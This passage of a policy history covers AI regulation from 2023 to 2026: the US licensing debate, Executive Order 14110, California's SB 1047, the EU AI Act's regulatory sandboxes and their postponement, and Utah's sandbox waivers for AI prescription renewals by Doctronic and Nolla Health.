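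Supporters of restriction concluded that open release of the strongest models was itself the danger because, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) puts it, nobody can reverse such a release. Opponents pointed to the people who would have to go without open models. Toh and Jain want to keep the most dangerous models closed, but their list of the benefits of open weights includes private use on one's own computers, adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a few suppliers. A company could no longer settle the question of open release for the whole market by restricting its own model, and in 2023 some developers asked governments to step in.

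### The licensing debate of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also called for independent audits and for safety tests before release. He said the scheme should spare start-ups and open-source projects. IBM's witness opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, favoured safety reviews before release but warned of regulatory capture, in which heavy requirements keep out small companies and achieve little else.

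Two months later, academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published a more detailed version, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear without warning in a new model, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and a model can spread quickly through publication or theft. The first is a reason to test models before release, and the third means that correcting mistakes afterwards may not be enough.

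Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to regulators, and a way to enforce the standards. A regulator could penalise companies that broke them, or the law could require a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. At a minimum, developers would assess each model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, decide on release according to the risk found, and repeat the assessment if new information emerged. The result could be unrestricted release, release with safeguards or no release. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law and that a badly designed scheme could stifle innovation.

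Jeremy Howard, an open-source developer whom they thank for his comments, published a long rebuttal. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a printing press in that its maker cannot guarantee how people will use it. Requiring such a guarantee would in effect forbid open release, he said, and leave the most powerful models with a few companies and governments. Howard thought this concentration of power was a greater danger than misuse.

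The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that licensing could work. The cost of training a given model falls every year, so a regulator would have to police more and more developers. They also expected licensing to reduce the number of suppliers, so one flaw could affect many products at once. That October, an open letter organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and harm competition. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research team, accused large companies of exaggerating the risk of extinction to hold back open-source rivals.

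Stigler's theory of regulation would explain why a market leader asked for licences that its competitors might struggle to get. Altman's proposed exemption for small developers counts against that explanation, although it would have protected only those who stayed well behind the leaders. An open-weight developer that caught up, as Meta intended to, would have needed a licence. Neither the letters nor the testimony shows OpenAI's motive. Licensing also had academic supporters, many of whom had no model to sell.

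### Executive Order 14110 and the cloud companies

Congress passed no licensing law. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) instead gave the Commerce Department 90 days from 30 October 2023 to start requiring companies that developed the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights and the results of their safety tests. The order did not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model.

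Until the department chose a better definition, the duty would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second would also have to report them. At full theoretical capacity, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to reach the threshold for a general model.

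Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Republicans objected that he had stretched it to regulate software without asking Congress, and the party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office. He revoked the order on his first day, 20 January 2025, which he could do without a vote in Congress.

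The order also required the Commerce Department to propose a rule for cloud providers, which the department did in January 2024. The rule would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreigner who trained a large model that could help in cyberattacks. Under the order, resellers' records had to include each customer's name, address, means of payment, telephone number and IP address at each login.

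Cloud and hosting companies objected in their comments, many through trade groups such as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so a rule about foreigners would also mean checking every American who rents a small server. The groups expected that customers who disliked the checks would move to providers abroad and that small hosting firms would struggle with the cost. They asked for a narrower definition of the services covered and more freedom for providers to design their own checks.

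The fear of losing customers is more convincing for ordinary web hosting, which companies sell worldwide, than for training frontier models, because few foreign providers could have offered enough advanced chips. A rule limited to very large training runs would have met much of the objection but abandoned the proposal's older purpose of exposing hackers who rent ordinary servers. The Biden administration left office without adopting the rule. Revoking Biden's order did not remove the whole legal basis for the identity checks, because they came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

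### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the bill that came closest to making pre-release safety duties law in America. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and, in its later versions, more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of these models if the modifications cost at least $10 million.

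Before training such a model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. The bill would also require operators of large computing clusters to identify all customers, foreign or domestic, who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

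Under California's safety bill, developers would judge their own models instead of needing a licence, and the attorney general could sue those that judged badly. The state Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, before most of the industry had mobilised against it.

### What the developers objected to

Meta objected to the liability the bill would create. It wrote to Wiener that developers could not publish open models if they had to answer for what strangers later did with them. Anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. This ruled out the most alarming reading, that Meta would have to recall a model from thousands of private computers. Developers still had to take care before release that other people's modifications would not make the model dangerous.

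OpenAI did not depend on open weights. In an August 2024 letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued instead that frontier AI was a matter of national security and that Congress, rather than individual states, should regulate it. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener answered that Kwon had criticised none of the bill's requirements, and that leaving would achieve nothing because the bill covered any company doing business in the state.

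Five months earlier, OpenAI had told a federal agency that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars should assess them for catastrophic risks and fix serious ones before release. SB 1047 would have required much the same from a similar group of companies. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI had been describing good practice and praising the federal government's voluntary approach. But its enthusiasm for binding rules had plainly cooled since Altman's testimony, and a legislature was now close to passing some. Google also opposed the bill. The leading developers' resistance counts against the idea that they simply wanted regulation to burden their rivals.

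In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and stopped the attorney general from penalising companies for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan after a disaster, which would give companies a reason to write good plans without officials dictating the contents.

Wiener accepted much of this in August. He removed the agency, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and asked developers to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The attorney general could still go to court before a disaster to stop an imminent threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI and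 Meta remained opposed.

### What start-ups and researchers feared

Almost no start-up would have had to test anything under SB 1047, since few could spend $100 million on training a model. They worried instead that larger developers would stop releasing the models that start-ups built on. For example, a company of eight people might have adapted one of Meta's open models to summarise medical records on a hospital's own computers. If Meta stopped publishing its best models, the company would have to build on an ageing one or rent a closed one. Renting would mean sending records to an outside server, which some hospitals will not do. An exemption for small companies could not help, because the rule would apply to Meta.

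More than 100 start-ups signed a letter from Y Combinator, an investor in young companies. They argued that the law should punish people who misuse a model instead of those who build one, and that the shutdown duty could amount to a ban on open-source AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that universities would lose the open models they used for research and teaching. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in a start-up she founded.

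Part of this opposition rested on the shutdown duty as first written, and Li repeated the objection after Wiener had narrowed the duty. The fear about supply was harder to dismiss, because it depended on how Meta's lawyers would read "reasonable care", and nobody outside the company could know that. Under Olson's theory, thousands of small firms that each faced an uncertain loss would be unlikely to campaign much. Investors overcame this problem because a firm with stakes in hundreds of start-ups has enough at risk to pay for lobbying that none of them would undertake alone.

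### The supporters and the veto

The Center for AI Safety's political arm and the youth group Encode Justice were among the bill's sponsors. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, called the bill a bare minimum for effective regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it, some against their employers' stated position, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, said the decision was tough but supported the bill.

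The amendments did not satisfy the bill's critics in Washington. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned but ill informed. Both chambers of the California legislature still passed the final version by wide margins at the end of August.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used for risky decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on better evidence and asked experts including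 Li to help develop them.

His first reason, about small models, sat oddly with the opposition's case because it implied a broader law, while start-ups and investors had complained that the bill was already too broad. In the same message he mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the warnings about companies leaving may also have influenced him. A year later he signed a lighter bill from Wiener that relied mainly on disclosure.

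## Europe requires AI sandboxes and then postpones them, 2021 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, a much broader law than SB 1047, had been in force for two months when Newsom vetoed that bill. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed the Act in April 2021. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. It also requires each of the 27 member states to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others, where companies can learn how to meet those duties. Financial regulators had mostly opened sandboxes by choice, but the member states had to have theirs running by 2 August 2026 and find the staff and money themselves.

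### How a European sandbox works

Suppose a company of ten people has built a program that ranks job applicants, and doubts whether its records and bias checks would satisfy the Act. It applies to its national authority for a place in its sandbox. *Article 58*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the amended text, requires the authority to judge the application by fair and transparent criteria and answer within three months. Small and medium-sized firms have priority and pay nothing, though the authority may recover exceptional costs. The company can apply together with an employer that wants to use the program.

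The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the test's objectives, conditions, timetable, methods and requirements. The authority supervises the work and gives guidance. If the program ranked women lower after a career break, the company would have to deal with the problem, and under Article 57 of the Act the authority could stop the test if there were no effective remedy. The length of the stay depends on the project's size and complexity, and the authority can extend it.

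At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and the results. The company can give the report to whoever later assesses whether the program meets the Act's requirements. The report should speed up that assessment but doesn't replace it. Participation has the same legal effect in every member state, so an assessor in one country can't ignore a test just because it took place in another.

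Article 57 also protects participants from fines, though it does not waive the rules themselves. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaking the AI Act. The protection covers another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in supervising the test and advised the company on how to comply.

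A company in a sandbox stays liable for any damage its test does to other people, so an applicant rejected by the system being tested could still sue for discrimination. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), a critical briefing for businesses, argues that this liability deters developers in health and employment. But they would face the same claims if they sold their products without entering a sandbox, so the liability rule limits the benefit of a sandbox more than it discourages them from entering one.

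Companies can only tell whether some products work by testing them with real users. In a sandbox, the authority and the company agree on specific safeguards for such a test. The Act also lets companies test many high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that this requires an approved test plan and the participants' consent. A company with good lawyers might prefer this to months of supervision, although it would give up the sandbox's protection from fines.

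### The Commission's detailed rules

The Act left much of the procedure to an implementing regulation, binding rules that the Commission adopts under powers the Act gives it. The Commission published a draft only in December 2025, eight months before the sandboxes were due to open. The draft let authorities recover costs from larger companies while small firms took part free, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

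The Commission has since adopted the final version, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. The Greek business site newmoney reports in *ΕΕ* that applicants must show that their product is not yet on the market, or that they have changed it enough to need new testing. National authorities must give small firms technical guidance, procedural help and regulatory monitoring free of charge.

The entry condition makes it hard for a company to use a sandbox to shelter a product it already sells. It also excludes some firms that might badly need advice. A company that has sold the same recruitment program for years, and only now discovers that the law classes the program as high-risk, would have to alter it substantially before applying.

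### Spain starts and most states wait

By August 2025, a year before the deadline, only Spain had a sandbox running. Five states were setting one up, four had said they would, and sixteen had announced no plans. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), takes these figures from *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. They add up to 26, one fewer than the EU's 27 member states.

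The count also depends on the definition of a sandbox. *Unlocking Innovation* includes Denmark's, which the data protection authority runs with the digital agency. That sandbox dealt with data protection and only planned to cover the AI Act, so Ahern could reasonably leave it out. In the same overview, Austria was considering a sandbox through its AI advice service, while Bulgaria and Ireland had mentioned the idea in strategy papers but had not designed one. Germany was drafting a general law on sandboxes, and its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has tested the procedure in a simulation, described in its *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

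Marcelin still used the August 2025 figures in April 2026, and Shaping Tomorrow still used them after the EU changed the deadline that summer. Some states have probably made progress since August 2025. Shaping Tomorrow cites a March 2026 OECD article as evidence of credible programmes in both Spain and Luxembourg, which would already make "only Spain" out of date.

Spain gave its AI sandbox a legal basis in a royal decree of 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. The sandbox opened in 2025 and admitted 12 high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk requirements did not yet apply to any of them, so the companies were practicing compliance with rules that would bind them later.

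The pilot's main public product is a set of guidelines that the Spanish AI authority, AESIA, published in December 2025 to help other companies comply. Firms that never applied, or that AESIA turned down, can therefore use some of what the participants learned. This partly answers Knight and Mitchell's complaint about the advantage that admitted firms gain. But the guidelines are weak evidence about the pilot's effect on the 12 systems, and they don't establish whether the systems became safer, the companies saved money, or any product reached customers sooner.

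### How the deadline moved

In late 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that would postpone the high-risk rules because the technical standards explaining how to meet them were late. Member states, not the Commission, proposed postponing the sandboxes too.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views of 21 governments in February 2026. Hungary and Italy asked to move the sandbox deadline to 2 December 2027, the proposed start of the first high-risk rules. Hungary argued that sandboxes would mainly serve providers of high-risk systems, who could use them properly only once the standards existed and the rules applied.

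Hungary had a point about the standards, because a company can't fully test its product against requirements that nobody has spelled out. Its argument about the date was less convincing, because a sandbox that opens on the day a rule takes effect is too late to help anyone prepare for it, and Spain had already produced useful guidance without the standards.

Sweden, more worried about money, wanted the law to state that an EU-level sandbox would bring no extra budgetary cost, that combining sandbox plans with plans for real-world tests would require no new administrative structures, and that companies would pay for tests outside a sandbox. Denmark wanted cooperation between national sandboxes to remain voluntary, and Germany saw no need for a legal duty to cooperate. Spain, which already had a sandbox, did not object to the changes.

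In their comments on the sandbox articles, no government asked the EU to drop the requirement. Austria opposed delaying the high-risk rules. It proposed that they take effect on time but that authorities wait before imposing penalties, and meanwhile give guidance and request corrections. In effect, this would have temporarily given every company the guidance and relief from penalties that the Act reserves for companies admitted to a sandbox.

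Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Council, where the governments negotiate, adopted the December date in its March 2026 position. The final agreement with the European Parliament set the earlier date of 2 August 2027. This leaves four months between the opening of the last national sandboxes and the start of the first high-risk rules. A company that applied on the day one of these sandboxes opened could wait three of those months for an answer. Makers of products with built-in AI, such as medical devices, have more time because the rules for them start in August 2028.

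The governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It extended real-world testing outside sandboxes to AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. It also let companies include their real-world testing plan in the sandbox plan, so they negotiate one document instead of two.

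The law requires the EU to give its AI Office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget procedure, but leaves out Sweden's wording on costs. Denmark and Germany got closer to what they wanted, since authorities "may" support joint sandboxes but do not have to.

### A sandbox run from Brussels

The omnibus also allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, to open its own sandbox for the systems that it alone supervises. These include most products built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, would be eligible. A national authority would normally supervise a start-up's recruitment program, even if it used the same models.

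Several governments disliked giving the AI Office so much to supervise. The Netherlands feared that EU officials might inspect the premises of national agencies that used AI, and that nobody could act if the AI Office declined a case. Poland expected most AI supervision to move to the European level if a few companies continued to dominate the market. Germany agreed that the AI Office should oversee products from the developers of the riskiest models, but did not want it to displace specialist regulators in fields such as finance.

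Portugal asked whether joining the EU-level sandbox would limit what national authorities could later do about a product. The final text protects member states' right to run sandboxes for systems they supervise, a clarification Slovakia had welcomed. It also leaves many public-sector and financial systems outside the AI Office's supervision. Organisations that only use someone else's AI mostly remain under national supervision.

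These governments were defending their own authority, as New York was in 2018. They accepted the AI Office's sandbox after winning limits on the office's powers.

### The data protection authorities

An AI sandbox will often involve personal data, such as the career histories in the recruitment company's files. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop certain systems in the public interest, under strict conditions. Data protection authorities had reason to care who would supervise the tests, because if the AI Office ran a sandbox without them, it might approve a way of handling data that they considered unlawful.

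In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for national authorities to directly help supervise data in the EU-level sandbox, Taylor Wessing reports. They also worried that the AI Office's new powers would interfere with the independent supervision of AI used by EU institutions. Ireland asked in its comments how the AI Office would work with data protection authorities. It also wanted more attention to safeguards in real-world tests, where a mistake can affect people outside a controlled trial.

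The final law largely meets these concerns. Authorities that run a sandbox must involve the relevant data protection authorities in supervising the use of personal data, and the Commission's detailed rules must cover their role. The law applies the duties of national authorities to the AI Office "where relevant", which leaves a little doubt about which duties apply. The European Data Protection Supervisor still oversees systems used by EU institutions and may open a separate sandbox for them.

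The authorities were defending their own powers, but participants also stood to benefit if the authorities succeeded. If a data protection authority stays out of a test, it can still fine the company for breaking data protection law, even if the company faithfully followed the AI regulator's advice. The drawback of involving both authorities is that they may have different views and must agree before the company can rely on their advice.

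### Opposition or lack of means?

Governments might have postponed the sandboxes because they didn't want them, or because they couldn't get them ready. The omnibus cites late standards and slow work by national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, but gives no separate reason for postponing the sandboxes.

There is good evidence that member states lacked the means to open sandboxes on time. Marcelin notes that the Commission's detailed rules were still missing in April 2026, so states had to design their sandboxes and recruit and train staff without knowing the final requirements. Germany asked for more time to choose its supervisory authorities, or at least for a pause before the Commission took legal action against late states, and Ireland wanted the EU to consider the idea. A country can hardly open a sandbox before it has decided who will supervise AI. *EU adopts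 new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) also reports that industry and member states worried about whether companies and regulators would be ready.

Governments showed little sign of opposing sandboxes in principle. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that on 4 December 2026 governments agreed a recommendation on sandboxes of all kinds, which encourages states to work together across borders and set clear terms for entry, liability and ending a test that goes wrong. The recommendation also recognises temporary exemptions from legal requirements, which go further than the AI Act's protection from fines. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal for this recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

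A recommendation isn't binding, though, and costs a government almost nothing to support. Running a sandbox requires officials who understand both machine learning and the law, and a finance ministry willing to pay them. Sweden's comments suggest how a government could favour sandboxes but resist the spending needed to make them work.

Shortages also can't fully explain the delays, because Spain faced some of the same ones and still opened its sandbox, without finished standards or the Commission's detailed rules. Spain had decided earlier than others that a sandbox was worth the trouble. For many of the sixteen states without plans, low priority is probably a better explanation than hostility or inability. Under the law, a state that did nothing faced no immediate loss, and the companies that might have used its sandbox did not yet have to comply with the high-risk rules.

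More time will help member states that are hiring staff or waiting for guidance, but it will do less for those that have not made a decision. Some of those may open a sandbox in name only. Because participation counts equally across the EU, companies may also choose the least demanding authority, as Marcelin warns. American consumer groups had feared similar competition between states. The Commission's common rules should limit this competition in the EU, but they can't give small authorities the expertise of large ones.

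### What a frontier developer would gain

The companies with the most powerful models need a sandbox less than the recruitment company does. They can afford their own lawyers, and the AI Act doesn't require permission to release a general-purpose model. The Act's sandboxes are for AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. Separate duties apply to the models these products run on, and only the Commission enforces them. A developer that wanted to know whether a new model was too good at cyberattacks would get little help from a process designed for high-risk products.

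A sandbox could still be useful to a frontier developer that entered a high-risk field itself, for example by selling its own system for screening job applicants. The developer would be protected from fines during the test and would receive a report to support the later assessment. It might also gain influence over guidance and future standards. CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, encourages companies to enter sandboxes partly for this reason. If the AI Office learned good practice mainly from one large developer, smaller rivals might later have to copy methods that suited that developer, which would be a mild case of the regulatory capture that Stigler and Allen describe.

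In theory, the priority for small firms reduces this risk. But few small firms develop both a general-purpose model and the product that runs on it, which is the usual way into the AI Office's sandbox. The Netherlands expects more small firms to do both as such models become easier to build. Until then, large developers may be the sandbox's main candidates.

Probably no frontier developer has entered the EU-level sandbox. The law permits but does not require the AI Office to open one, and under the original proposal it would have started only in 2028, according to CMS. Marcelin's account of the Spanish pilot doesn't identify the companies behind the 12 systems.

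Frontier developers will probably find it harder to use national sandboxes, because the omnibus gives the AI Office sole supervision of most of their own products. Italy wanted the law to state that nobody could test these products until the EU-level sandbox was running. The final text omits that sentence, but a national authority that admitted ChatGPT would still be supervising a product outside its powers. OpenAI and its competitors may therefore have no European sandbox to apply to until the AI Office opens one.

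## Sandboxes that waive rules in the United States and Britain, 2024 to 2026

Utah's AI sandbox can let a company do something the law forbids, whereas Europe's sandboxes protect a company that makes an honest mistake while trying to follow the law. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy opened in July 2024, according to Government Technology, and soon signed agreements with the makers of ElizaChat, the mental-health app for teenagers, and with Dentacor, which helps dentists diagnose certain conditions. In January 2026 it let a company called Doctronic use software to renew patients' prescriptions, which no other state had allowed.

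### How Doctronic got its waiver

Doctronic runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that its founders approached Utah partly because they thought the state had the most mature AI sandbox. In their application, they argued that all but five of Utah's counties had too few primary care doctors, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without speaking to the patient. If software renewed these prescriptions, they argued, doctors would have more time and fewer patients would go without medicine for lack of a refill.

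The company's main evidence was its own staff's study of 500 online urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's 81% of the time. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

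The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) was signed in October 2025, despite being titled a draft. It lets Doctronic authorise renewals for 12 months, extendable once by up to a year. The Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the state's licensing laws, promised not to act against the company for unlicensed practice. It made a similar promise to any doctor named on a renewal who never dealt with the patient. Harmed patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover the state's losses from any claim.

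To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks the label against Surescripts, a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. A doctor takes over if the case is complicated, or if the patient or the pharmacist asks for one. The software may not prescribe a new drug, change the treatment or renew a controlled substance.

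Doctors' supervision was to shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would check every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor would check every renewal after it had gone to the pharmacy. From then on, doctors would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no score the company must reach before moving to the next phase.

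### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board advises the state on regulating doctors. Its chair, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news reports when it launched in January, more than two months after the state had signed. The state had not consulted the board, although Doctronic's application had promised to share results with the board and presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn.

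On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, since the dose may need changing or a new medicine may interact with the old one. Without this step, it said, patients might stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The board also complained that the state had put AI and "other financial motivations" ahead of safety.

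The state refused the next day. The heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they denied having any financial interest in the company. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that it had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing outside a public meeting.

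The reply about doctors' approval was a good answer for the first phase, but the board was also worried about later renewals, which would reach patients before any doctor saw them. The state said Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before reaching that stage.

The pilot survived mainly because the board had no power to stop it. The legislature had created the programme in 2024, and the division with the power to enforce the licensing laws had signed the agreement. The board could only embarrass the state, and it partly succeeded. Public Citizen, a national consumer group, and the American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote letters raising similar concerns.

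### What the first results show

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewal in 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a recent laboratory result, in the other six or so. A second doctor reviewed those cases and usually found the renewal acceptable, leaving about two that neither doctor approved. Doctors thought about nine of the 28 referrals were overcautious.

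These figures are encouraging for a first version, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* notes that the doctors also judged each case on the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a stomach ulcer, the reviewer might not know that the patient had one. Smith gave the Inquirer a similar example about blood thinners, which were on Doctronic's list and become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding.

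In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded to the problem by considering whether to require access to patients' ordinary medical records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists changes to the pilot that include better use of these records, an independent check of the company's data and clearer terms on liability. The state also removed at least one drug from the list of about 190. The Inquirer reports that the removals included a medicine for irregular heartbeats.

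About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But serious harm from a renewal is probably rare, so a small test can easily miss it. If none of the 250 patients in the first phase were seriously harmed, the state could be 95% confident only that the rate of serious harm was below about 1.2%, which would still allow up to 1,200 cases among 100,000 patients.

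Outside researchers looked for failures more directly by attacking Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports their claim that flaws persisted after they warned the company, though the renewal service has some safeguards that the public chatbot lacks. The AI office accepted the potential weaknesses but thought they were unlikely to harm a typical user.

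The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases. It had heard that patients liked that they could use the service at any hour and in several languages. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, in which doctors approved every renewal.

### Were doctors protecting patients or their income?

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts model laws for licensing medical AI, told the Inquirer that resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, hopes that software will eventually order tests and analyse the results, letting each doctor manage thousands more patients. Utah would then need fewer doctors for the same number of patients, so doctors' fears have some basis.

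However, doctors often regard renewals as a chore, which makes them an odd place to start defending that income. Doctronic's application cites an American Medical Association (AMA) article on how doctors could save two hours a day by renewing prescriptions once a year. Year-long prescriptions also weaken the board's claim that every renewal needs a fresh assessment, since they let a patient collect several supplies of medicine without one. The board's argument is stronger for blood thinners than for allergy tablets, and both were on the list.

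Groups with less money at stake made similar objections. Public Citizen (2026) asked the state to defer to the board and warned that doctors under pressure to work quickly might approve whatever the software recommended. It wanted a licensed clinician to remain responsible for every renewal after a meaningful review of the patient's circumstances. It would therefore object to any waiver that removed this review, regardless of the test plan.

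The American College of Physicians (2026) was more open to compromise. It opposed letting the software work alone until independent evidence showed that this was safe, effective and fair, with doctors still providing appropriate oversight. It also pointed out that a tool's high rate of agreement with doctors does not prove that it is safe to use without them. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said later that year that AI practising medicine alone should meet the same high standards as people, and that he didn't think it could.

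The board offered to help Utah find safe uses for AI. Its most specific complaint was that the state had left it out, and events after April suggest that this mattered a great deal. The AI office set up a joint working group with the board and invited it to help assess about 40 new proposals. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who had criticised the Doctronic contract for being unclear about who was responsible for injuries, appeared on the office's list of health advisers. The board's clinical worries may still have been sincere, because being able to see the data and influence the safeguards also gives it less reason to fear for patients.

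### From renewals to new prescriptions

In March 2026 Utah gave a second company, Legion Health, a waiver to renew psychiatric medicines, including common antidepressants. On 5 October it announced three more health pilots. August AI would renew prescriptions for stable chronic conditions, Expect Fitness would draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and Nolla Health would prescribe acne treatments to patients who had never had them.

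Nolla's software scores a patient's acne from photographs at five angles and chooses from eight creams, gels and similar treatments. The company expects side effects no worse than redness, dryness or peeling. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

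Its agreement also sets a stricter requirement than Doctronic's for moving to the next phase. The software must match the reviewing doctor's decision at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that it should have stopped, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the software may do | Renew about 190 existing medicines | Start or renew eight acne treatments |
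| Doctor checks before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor checks every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Score needed to advance | None in the agreement | 95% agreement and no missed stops |
| Licensing board consulted first | No | Yes |

The state also fixed a smaller problem with timing. Doctronic's 12 months began when the parties signed, so it lost more than two months before launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's 12 months when customers can use the product.

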